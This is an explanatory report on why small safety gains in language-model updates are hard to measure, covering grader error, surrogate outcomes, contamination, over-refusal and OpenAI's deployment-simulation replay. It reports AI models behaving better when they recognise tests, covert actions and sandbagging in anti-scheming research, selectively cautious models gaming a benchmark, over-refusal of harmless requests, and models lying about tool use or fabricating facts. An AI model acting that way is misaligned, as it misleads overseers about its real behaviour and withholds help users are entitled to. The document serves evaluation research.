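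A frozen control does not measure how much a new training run would differ, so Xu and colleagues also repeated the training with three seeds, comparing two methods. STaR trains the model on its own answers that match the known solution. The majority-vote method needs no solutions and keeps the answers that agree with most of the model's other attempts. The table gives the number of problems lost per problem gained, on the same 175 problems.

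| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Majority vote | 0.55 | 1.53 | 1.33 |

If the researchers had run only the first seed, the majority-vote method would have looked like the less destructive of the two. With either of the other seeds, it lost more problems than it gained, and its accuracy fell. The usual error bar, computed by resampling the problems, would have understated this variation. For the method's first run, it gave an interval from 0.46 to 0.79, about a third as wide as the range across the three seeds.

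Xu and colleagues also tried a reinforcement-learning version of the method, which rewards answers that agree with the majority. All three of its runs on the harder problems collapsed into endless repetition, after one, two and three updates. Three seeds were enough to show that this set-up fails, but too few to show when it fails or to rank STaR against the majority-vote method. The researchers chose not to pool the seeds into a single significance test.

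The study's refusal test, the closest of its tests to a safety evaluation, measured whether self-training makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In a first version with 10 prompts, refusals fell by 10 percentage points, which looked credible because earlier papers had reported that self-training erodes safety. A larger test, with 50 prompts sampled four times each, did not consistently reproduce the drop. Three repeats of it on the same stored STaR model gave falls of 5.0, 1.0 and 0.5 points, and three on the majority-vote model gave falls of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. The 11.5-point fall was statistically significant and could have been published as a finding if it had been the only run.

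The larger test doesn't show that self-training is harmless either. Because the four answers to each prompt resemble each other, the test could reliably detect only changes of about eleven points or more. Xu and colleagues therefore reported a bound on the change rather than concluding that there was none. Detecting a one-point change with the same design would take about 6,000 prompts.

Their grader was a rule that counted a response as a refusal if a typical refusal phrase appeared in its first 400 characters. If training had taught the model to deflect politely without such a phrase, the rule would have recorded a loss of safety. The researchers acknowledged that they had not checked whether this happened.

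### How grading errors distort a small gain

Developers increasingly use a language model as the grader, because people can't read tens of thousands of responses for every update. Two numbers describe the errors of any grader. Sensitivity is the share of truly undesired responses that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. If the true rate of undesired responses is *p*, then

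observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The second part is false alarms. When failures are rare, it can easily exceed the first, because almost all responses are acceptable and wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

Suppose the grader in the running example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. For the old version, it flags 0.90% of all responses correctly and 0.99% wrongly, a total of 1.89%. For the new version, the total is 1.71%. The real reduction of 20% therefore looks like a reduction of about 9%. With separate inputs for each version, the developer would need about 88,000 inputs per version to detect it, instead of 35,000.

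The examples so far assume that the grader has the same error rates on both versions, which shrinks the measured gain but doesn't create a false one. If the update also changes the model's style, the error rates may change too. A version that adds warnings and sounds more cautious could trigger fewer false alarms even if its advice is no better. The next table shows how small a drop in false alarms can produce an apparent gain, with sensitivity held at 90%.

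| True change | Specificity, old and new | Observed rates | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% to 0.8% | 99.0% and 99.0% | 1.89% and 1.71% | 9% lower |
| None | 99.0% and 99.2% | 1.89% and 1.69% | 10% lower |
| 1.0% to 0.8% | 99.0% and 98.8% | 1.89% and 1.91% | 1% higher |

A difference of 0.2 points in the grader's specificity between the two versions is enough to make the whole gain appear when there is none, or to hide it when it is real. Grading more responses does not remove this error, and neither does running both versions on the same inputs, because the error depends on how the new version writes.

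In principle the developer can correct for grading errors. Solving the formula for *p* gives

*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a set of responses that people have labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

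For a small gain, however, the correction requires very precise estimates. To find out whether specificity differs by 0.2 points between the versions, people would have to label about 35,000 acceptable responses from each. With that many human labels, the developer could compare the versions directly without the automated grader.

Applying a grader's error rates from one model to another can make a comparison less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, using questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large. Correcting both models with shared error rates increased this apparent deficit to 33.0 points. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident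 in the wrong answer. A different correction, fitted separately to each model's answers, gave the right direction but overestimated Gemma's lead at about 14 points.

The grader in this example did little better than chance on Gemma's biology answers. It was considerably better in mathematics, but its raw verdicts still put Gemma 4.6 points behind Qwen when the two models were almost equally accurate. Two versions of one model should be more alike than Gemma and Qwen are, so the grader's errors on them should be more alike too. But measuring the effect of a safety update requires those errors to match to within a fraction of 0.2 points, and Fiedler warns that near-ties are fragile even when the measured error rates look similar.

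### How consistent model graders are

The grader's verdicts may also depend on how the developer words its instructions. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave graders records of what AI agents had done and a written safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Three people checked that each rewording was equivalent. The researchers also ran the identical prompt three times, so that they could subtract the changes in verdict that occur even without rewording.

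In the four small models that Weng and colleagues tested, equivalent rewordings of the policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that baseline. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy caused the most changes in three of the models. Between 18% and 43% of the changes affected cases that human annotators had found clear. The graders did follow the policy, since switching from a strict version to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no changes beyond the baseline under equivalent rewordings, although 31% of the changes it did show were on clear cases. Half of the cases in the main sample were ambiguous, compared with about 10% in the benchmark they came from, so verdicts on a more typical set would probably change less often.

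*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) found the same weakness in a broader test of 25 graders on tasks unrelated to safety. Each grader judged 880 items under two wordings of the same question, and the researchers again subtracted the grader's disagreement with itself. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The effect was about three times as large for ratings from one to five as for the next most affected task, where the grader chose between two options. This is some reason to ask a safety grader for a yes or no rather than a score. The researchers withdrew an earlier edition of the benchmark, which had overstated the problem because one of its wordings reversed the meaning of yes and no.

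### Checking the grader

If the developer rewords the grading instructions between testing the old and new versions, the rewording could hide the gain even if its effect is only a tenth of the size that Weng and colleagues found. Both versions therefore need the same grader, with the same instructions and settings. Companies sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name, so the developer should record the exact release. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that lists this release, the date of the check, the number of repeat runs and how the grader performed when the wording changed.

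Developers can't always keep a grader, because providers retire old models. But they can keep the responses from the old version of the model they are testing and regrade them whenever the grader changes, so that each comparison uses a single grader. If people have labelled some of those responses, developers can also check the new grader against the labels, as Fiedler notes. Regrading is useful even when the grader isn't supposed to have changed. If a grader flagged 1.89% of the stored responses in spring and flags 1.69% of the same responses in autumn, the grader has changed. Developers who compared the old version's spring grades with a new version's autumn grades would have wrongly credited the new version with that drop.

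Using a fixed grader, regrading stored responses or running a frozen control won't reveal an error that depends on style, because the stored responses and the control's responses are all in the old style. To find it, people have to read responses from both versions in random order, without labels showing which version wrote them. Reviewers may still guess the version from its style, but they can judge the content without being told which answer is supposed to be better.

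People need to read only the responses the grader flags. With 35,000 inputs per version, the grader in the running example would flag about 660 responses from the old version and 600 from the new. If people check all of these and discard the false alarms, the grader's specificity no longer affects the measured rates. Those rates become 0.90% and 0.72%, which restores the measured reduction to 20%.

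The remaining risk is that the grader misses more failures in the new version. Its sensitivity would have to fall from 90% to 72% to account for the whole gain. A sample of about 70 failures from each version would be enough to detect a drop that large, but reviewers would have to find those failures without the grader's help. At a failure rate of 1%, that means reading about 7,000 randomly chosen responses per version.

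## When a better test score does not mean a safer system

Even with enough questions and a perfect grader, a test measures only how the two versions answer its questions, while the developer wants to know how they behave in use. Medical researchers use the term "surrogate outcome" for a convenient measure that stands in for the outcome people care about, as blood pressure does for strokes and tumour shrinkage does for survival. According to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024), estimates of the share of trials with a surrogate as their main outcome range from 20% to 78%, depending on the field and the definition. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. Developers use benchmarks for much the same reasons, and they run the same risk that an intervention improves the surrogate while the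 real outcome stays the same or gets worse.

### A drug that improved the surrogate and raised mortality

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats, often without noticing them, are more likely to die suddenly than other survivors. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether these drugs also prevent deaths, as seemed reasonable to expect.

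The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the researchers tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and the researchers then randomly assigned these patients to receive either the drug or a placebo. Over the next ten months, on average, 56 of the 730 patients assigned to the drugs encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

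The drugs had improved the surrogate in every patient in the comparison, but they more than doubled the death rate. Extra beats did predict death, but suppressing them did not remove the danger, and the drugs caused harm that a recording of extra beats could not show. Without the placebo group, doctors would have seen better recordings and a death rate of 7.7%, and could easily have blamed the deaths on the original heart attacks.

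The trial did not show that suppressing extra beats is dangerous for everyone. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the result to heart conditions that the trial never studied. A surrogate can be valid for one treatment or group of patients and misleading for another.

### What a valid surrogate requires

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard, which *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, sets out. A test for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. For that, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must capture the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome. For a model update, a simplified version of the second condition is

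P(harm | score, version) = P(harm | score)

Once someone knows the score, learning which version of the system got it should not change their estimate of the harm. The arrhythmia drugs badly violated this condition. A patient whose extra beats had disappeared because of a drug was in more danger than the recording indicated.

*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that even a surrogate that meets Prentice's criteria can mislead, because something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. This can cause a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. General capability could be such a common cause among language models. More capable models may score higher on a safety test and also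 cause fewer accidents, but that doesn't mean training a model to score higher will prevent accidents.

The more convincing check is to compare many past interventions and see whether those that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. A developer could do this with earlier updates by comparing each update's change in benchmark score with the change in the outcome in ordinary use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) finds that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the outcomes they are supposed to represent. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) separates the assumptions that researchers can check with conversation data alone from those that require data on what happened to patients.

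Detecting a small gain requires a more accurate surrogate than detecting a large one. Suppose that, across past updates, a benchmark has predicted the relative reduction in failures during real use to within 25 percentage points. If a new update cuts failures on the benchmark by 90%, the developer can be fairly sure that it also reduces failures in use. If it cuts them by 20%, as in the running example, failures in use could have changed by anything from a 45% reduction to a 5% increase.

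### Training on questions that resemble the test

The most familiar way to raise a score without improving the model is to train it on the test questions, which researchers call contamination. It often happens by accident because developers collect training text from the web, where people post benchmarks. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measured the effect by adding copies of a mathematics test to the training data of small models. With a single copy, the models did better than the study projected they could with any amount of training on clean data. The largest model had 344 million parameters, so the effect may differ in size in commercial models, but they are also affected. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, checked 20 benchmarks and found that some recent base models (models before any fine-tuning) could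 reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. Giving no credit for those questions changed the ranking of the models.

Developers can search their training data for exact copies of test questions, but reworded copies are much harder to find. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained models on reworded copies. Scores rose even on held-out questions from the same benchmark, though not on related benchmarks. Training on questions that only covered similar topics did not have this effect.

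A safety team can easily improve its model's benchmark score without making the model safer in use, even if it doesn't mean to. The team looks at the benchmark questions its model failed, writes training examples of the same kind, retrains the model and runs the benchmark again. Suppose the benchmark has 10,000 questions and the old model fails 100 of them. If the new examples fix 20 of those failures and do nothing for any other request, the failure rate drops from 1.0% to 0.8% on the benchmark and stays the same in use. Holding back part of the benchmark doesn't solve the problem, because the model also improves on the held-back questions. The team needs questions from a different source, preferably written after the training data were final.

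*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tried something close to this by updating the prompts of a 2024 safety benchmark. It scores each response as 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. With the same grader, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.20 lower on the new English prompts than on the old ones, and Kimi K2 scored 0.19 lower. The drop could be due to contamination or to the new prompts being harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets, so the comparison could not have shown any further improvement in those models.

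### Gains that come from general capability

A score can also rise because the model has become more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. For comparison, the paper cites a correlation of about 0.82 between the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams. More capable models did worse on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with a correlation of −0.67.

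The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of test. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues measured it in two ways on the same questions. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. Comparing different models by Brier score therefore mostly shows which is more accurate. The score may still be suitable for comparing two calibration techniques on a single model, because the model's accuracy hardly changes.

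These correlations come from a few dozen models and can be unstable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks for AI agents across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

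If a more capable model gives fewer wrong answers about medicines, its users are better off, but the safety technique may not be the cause. Suppose a developer adds safety examples to the training data of a new model that is also larger than the old one. The fall from 1.0% to 0.8% reflects both changes, and the safety examples may have contributed nothing. To find out whether they helped, the developer would also have to train the larger model without them. An update that only rewords an instruction avoids this problem because the underlying model stays the same.

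### Refusing more requests

A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on many safety tests because it would never give dangerous advice. A model that refuses harmless requests is over-refusing. Suppose that questions about medicines make up 3% of a service's traffic and account for a fifth of its undesired responses. If the developer counts refusals as acceptable, an update that refuses all such questions lowers the undesired rate from 1.0% to 0.8%, as in the running example. It also withholds acceptable answers to 2.8% of all requests, or 14 acceptable answers for every undesired response it prevents.

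Wang and colleagues found that a widely used metric rewards models for indiscriminately labelling records "unsafe". In the benchmark R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what AI agents did and labels each as safe or unsafe. The main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

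How often refusals of harmful and harmless requests go together depends on which models researchers compare. In Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the trade-off was strong. Across 134 models, scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that sound risky. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found practically no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful answers in 21 open models. One reason may be that several of their models almost never gave harmful answers, which leaves little variation to correlate. Their results also include models that escape the trade-off in both directions:

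| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did well on both measures, so a model can be safer without refusing more harmless requests. But a developer who reports only the last column can't show that an update didn't increase those refusals.

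Counting refusals misses some unhelpful answers. *EmoRSS* (2026) studied a method that makes models less likely to refuse harmless requests from people in emotional distress. Some replies did not refuse outright but acknowledged the person's feelings without answering the question, so human annotators counted the substantive replies. For one model, the number rose from 98 to 112 out of 128. For another, it rose from 110 to 119, but that model's rate of complying with harmful requests also rose, from 0.52% to 2.08%.

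### Behaving better during a test

A model with evaluation awareness, meaning it can recognize that it is being tested, may behave better in tests than with real users. If this affects the old and new versions equally, both look safer than they are, but the comparison between them may still be fair. The comparison is misleading if the update changes how often the model recognizes a test. Suppose the old version recognizes half of the test questions as tests, answers all of those acceptably and fails on 2.0% of the others. Its measured failure rate is 1.0%. If the new version recognizes 60% of the questions and is otherwise the same, its measured rate is 0.8%, even though both versions fail 2.0% of the time in real use.

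In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, investigated whether this had happened in their own experiment. They wanted to train models not to scheme, which means secretly pursuing goals that their developers do not share. As a surrogate for scheming, they measured the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, written principles against such behaviour and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

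These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often wrote that the situation might be a test. To see whether this affected behaviour, the researchers varied how much awareness of testing the reasoning contained. Covert actions became less frequent when the researchers increased this awareness and more frequent when they reduced it, so they could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

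The ratio between the old and new rates for o3 was about 32, far above Glasziou and colleagues' threshold of ten for doing without a randomized trial. But meeting that threshold doesn't prevent error when the treatment changes how the test works, and neither would randomly assigning test questions. The experiment is still good evidence that training changed the models' behaviour in tests. It doesn't show how much of the change carries over to situations the models take to be real.

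Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, looked for similar effects in open models, which are smaller and less capable than the leading commercial ones. They gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests with different introductions. With the original wording, the models complied 18.0% of the time on average. When the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, compliance fell to 13.2%, a relative cut of 27% without any change to the models. Compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. If the models had simply behaved better whenever they expected a test, telling them that the situation was real should have raised compliance. Both introductions may just have made the models more cautious. A model told that it is being graded may also behave differently from one that works this out for itself.

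The study also measured how well models can tell tests from ordinary use. The best open model rated a random test conversation as more likely to be a test than a random real one 71% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored 82%. On another set of prompts, designed so that the format didn't reveal which were tests, the best result was 62%. Several models had apparently been recognizing the typical layout of benchmark questions. Developers can therefore make tests harder to recognize by removing that layout or by using recordings of real conversations.

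Evaluators can also check for odd patterns in the answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the answers of many models to estimate how difficult each question in a safety benchmark is. They then secretly instructed some models to be extremely cautious only on certain questions, such as those about one type of harm. These models failed easy questions and passed hard ones, which is unlikely in normal results. A statistical test caught at least 80% of the manipulated runs, while wrongly flagging 10% of normal models. A model that is equally cautious on every question doesn't produce this pattern, so detecting it requires earlier results from the same model. A model that adjusts its behaviour without being instructed to may also be harder to catch.

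### OpenAI's update for sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, the default model in ChatGPT, to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that undesired responses became 65% to 80% less common, and gives three kinds of evidence for each of three problems. In the table, "August" and "October" are the versions of GPT-5 before and after the update.

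| Evidence | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compliant responses on a hard test, August to October, automated grader | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
| The same result as a fall in undesired responses | about 90% | about 60% | about 95% |
| Estimated fall in undesired responses in production traffic since August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
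| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

All nine results point in the same direction, and the changes are much larger than the one in the running example, so the new model probably follows OpenAI's definition of a good response more often. The size of the improvement is harder to estimate because the rows differ in the conversations they use, in who judged the responses and, for the clinicians, in the older model used for comparison.

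The hard tests favour the new model because they contain the old model's weak points and few of the new model's own. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built them around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. If two equally safe models each failed on 1% of requests, but on different ones, a test made up entirely of the first model's failures would give the first a score of 0% and the second about 99%. OpenAI's selection was probably less extreme, and the company warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

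Results also vary between tests of the same problem. On the hard test in the table, undesired responses about self-harm fell by about 60%. For the same two versions, the addendum reports a drop of 47% on a test about users who express an intent to harm themselves and 44% on a test about requests for self-harm instructions. These tests checked only that a response did not break OpenAI's content rules, so an unhelpful refusal could pass. Neither document reports a test of over-refusal. The new version did worse on a factual test in the addendum, giving false answers to 52% of the questions, up from 49%.

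The production figures come closest to what users experience, but OpenAI had to find the relevant conversations before it could judge the responses. It estimated that only 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and noted that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably when cases are this rare. The company did not publish the rates of undesired responses behind the percentages. The 65% reduction for self-harm can't be credited to retraining alone, because OpenAI attributes it to additional safeguards as well as the improved model. Around that time, the company had expanded access to crisis hotlines and begun to send some sensitive conversations to safer models.

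Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model with GPT-4o, which is older than the August version. For psychosis and mania, they found 39% fewer undesired responses, while the production estimate was a 65% reduction from the August version. If both figures applied to the same conversations and the same standard of judgment, the August version would have given about 74% more undesired responses than GPT-4o. That is possible, but different conversations and graders could also explain the gap.

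The clinicians reviewed 677 responses on psychosis and mania, 630 on self-harm and 507 on emotional reliance. If they divided the 677 about equally between the two models, a fall from 50% to 30.5% would be far too large to be chance, but a fall from 10% to 6.1%, the same 39% reduction, would not quite reach significance. Readers cannot tell which is closer to the truth without the absolute rates. Individual clinicians agreed between 71% and 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable.

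All these figures are OpenAI's own, and none of them measures what happened to users, such as whether people in a crisis contacted a hotline or a friend, or whether fewer came to harm. Clinicians' approval of a response is a reasonable surrogate for these outcomes, and it may be a good one in a field where good advice is fairly well understood. Manyara and colleagues recommend that researchers who rely on a surrogate also consider collecting data on the real outcome where they can, so that others can later check how well the surrogate predicted it.

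OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a further update. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to notice risks that become clear only over a long conversation or several separate ones. A separate model writes short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can consult later. On internal tests with long conversations, "safe-response performance" improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. On tests that spanned several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

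OpenAI again left out the absolute rates, which makes these results even harder to interpret. If a 50% improvement means that the share of safe responses rose by half, it could have risen from 40% to 60%, which removes a third of the failures, or from 60% to 90%, which removes three quarters. The October figures described falls in undesired responses, so readers can't compare the two updates. This time OpenAI did check whether the notes made ordinary conversations worse, and found that users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. It gave no estimate for production traffic and didn't report what happened to users afterwards.

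## Replaying recorded conversations through a new model

A developer with existing users can test a new version of a model by replaying recorded conversations. The new version writes the next response in each conversation, and the developer grades the results. This tests the model on what users typed in ordinary use rather than on questions someone selected. Because the inputs are fixed, the old and new versions can both answer them.

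Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested replay on several releases of ChatGPT. They work at OpenAI and call the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
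2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next response in a copy of the production system.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before, and add any to the list.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often the grader flags it. That share is the forecast for the rate after release.
5. After the release, apply the same grader to the candidate's real conversations and compare the result with the forecast.

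The last step makes replay unusually easy to check because it can show that the forecast was wrong. Replay also reduces evaluation awareness. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged nearly all the conventional ones but only 5.1% of replayed conversations, about the same as for real conversations (5.4%).

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about having used a tool.

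### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared replay with two simpler methods. One was a set of tests OpenAI already used, made up of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other was to assume that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

The researchers used both replay and the difficult prompts to predict changes in nine categories of disallowed content across three releases. The production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these 27 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts in seven. Part of the gap comes from the extremism category, where the difficult prompts had drawn no failures from any model. They therefore predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong all three times. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and the difficult prompts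 seven times.

In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay predicted the direction correctly eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, which is little better than chance. Some of these changes were too small for anyone to know their true direction. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, the rate of unsafe responses about self-harm went from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000, or about 11 incidents in each sample.

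For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their forecasts, filing the predictions and the planned analysis before looking at the outcomes. Their main hypothesis was that replay would be more accurate than assuming no change, but the data did not support it (*p* = 0.66). If the two methods were equally accurate, replay would do at least this well by chance about two thirds of the time.

How the forecasts were produced also affects how far they can be trusted. Williams and colleagues filed the first set before the release, then improved the simulation and filed a second set the day before they looked at the outcomes. They later found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods. The *p*-value for the comparison with difficult prompts went from 0.13 to 0.006 to 0.047, and the researchers warn against treating the last figure as confirmation. The comparison with a forecast of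 no change was never significant.

Replay was more accurate than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. The table shows rates per 100,000 responses for five categories.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
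| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools tripled, and replay had predicted this almost exactly. Fabricated facts became 20% more common, a change about as large as in the running example, but replay had predicted that they would fall by more than half.

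OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the median error of the forecasts as a factor of 1.5. If errors of that size applied to the running example, where the true new rate is 0.8%, half of all forecasts would be below 0.53% or above 1.2%. A developer who assumed that the update did nothing would be wrong by a factor of only 1.25 and would usually come closer than replay. Neither that assumption nor a forecast that could easily have come out at 0.6% or 1.2% provides evidence about the update.

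This comparison makes replay look somewhat less accurate than it would be for more common failures, because most of the tracked behaviours have rates far below 1%, and small counts add random error. At a failure rate of 1%, the error from small counts would shrink, but the rest would remain.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the recorded conversations differ from those that the new model will have, or because the copy of the production system differs from the real one. Let *r*(A → B) be the rate when model A answers conversations recorded with model B, and let *r*(A) be A's actual rate in production. The error of the GPT-5.4 forecast then splits into two factors:

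*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

In the first bracket, GPT-5.4 writes all the responses, and only the source of the conversations differs. In the second, GPT-5.4 answers its own recorded conversations again. This works like a frozen control. Neither the model nor the conversations have changed, so any gap beyond chance must come from the copy of the system. The two errors can also have opposite signs and partly cancel.

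Imperfections in the copy caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The worst actual forecast was off by a factor of 21. It concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors arose mainly because they had generated the responses with different software from the production system's, a mismatch they have since corrected.

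Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, also provides some evidence for replay. The researchers later ran their automated search on a simulation of that release and found that the search would have exposed the behaviour before the release. They describe this evidence as limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

Better engineering can make a replay more realistic, but it can't make recorded requests match future ones. Requests change with the seasons, the news and the product's features. In the median category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during that time. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and concluded that the most recent ones might have been better.

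Agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, are harder to replay. An unreleased model could do real damage if it acted on live systems, so the researchers had another language model simulate each tool's output. They gave this simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge model then had to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. It picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids.

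### Rare behaviours and public conversations

OpenAI says that its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000 messages. To have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in that sample, it would have to occur about once in 67,000 messages. Measuring a small change takes far more data. Detecting a 20% cut from a rate of 0.010% takes 3.5 million responses per version, more than twice the number of conversations in the whole study.

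Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then giving each one less weight in the total. This would produce more incidents from the same number of responses. It would not help with failures that only a new feature makes possible, because no recorded conversation contains that feature.

Researchers outside OpenAI have no access to its logs, so the study also tested WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had received free access to older versions of ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. The study's researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts missed the production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts were correct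 about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, versus 50% by chance.

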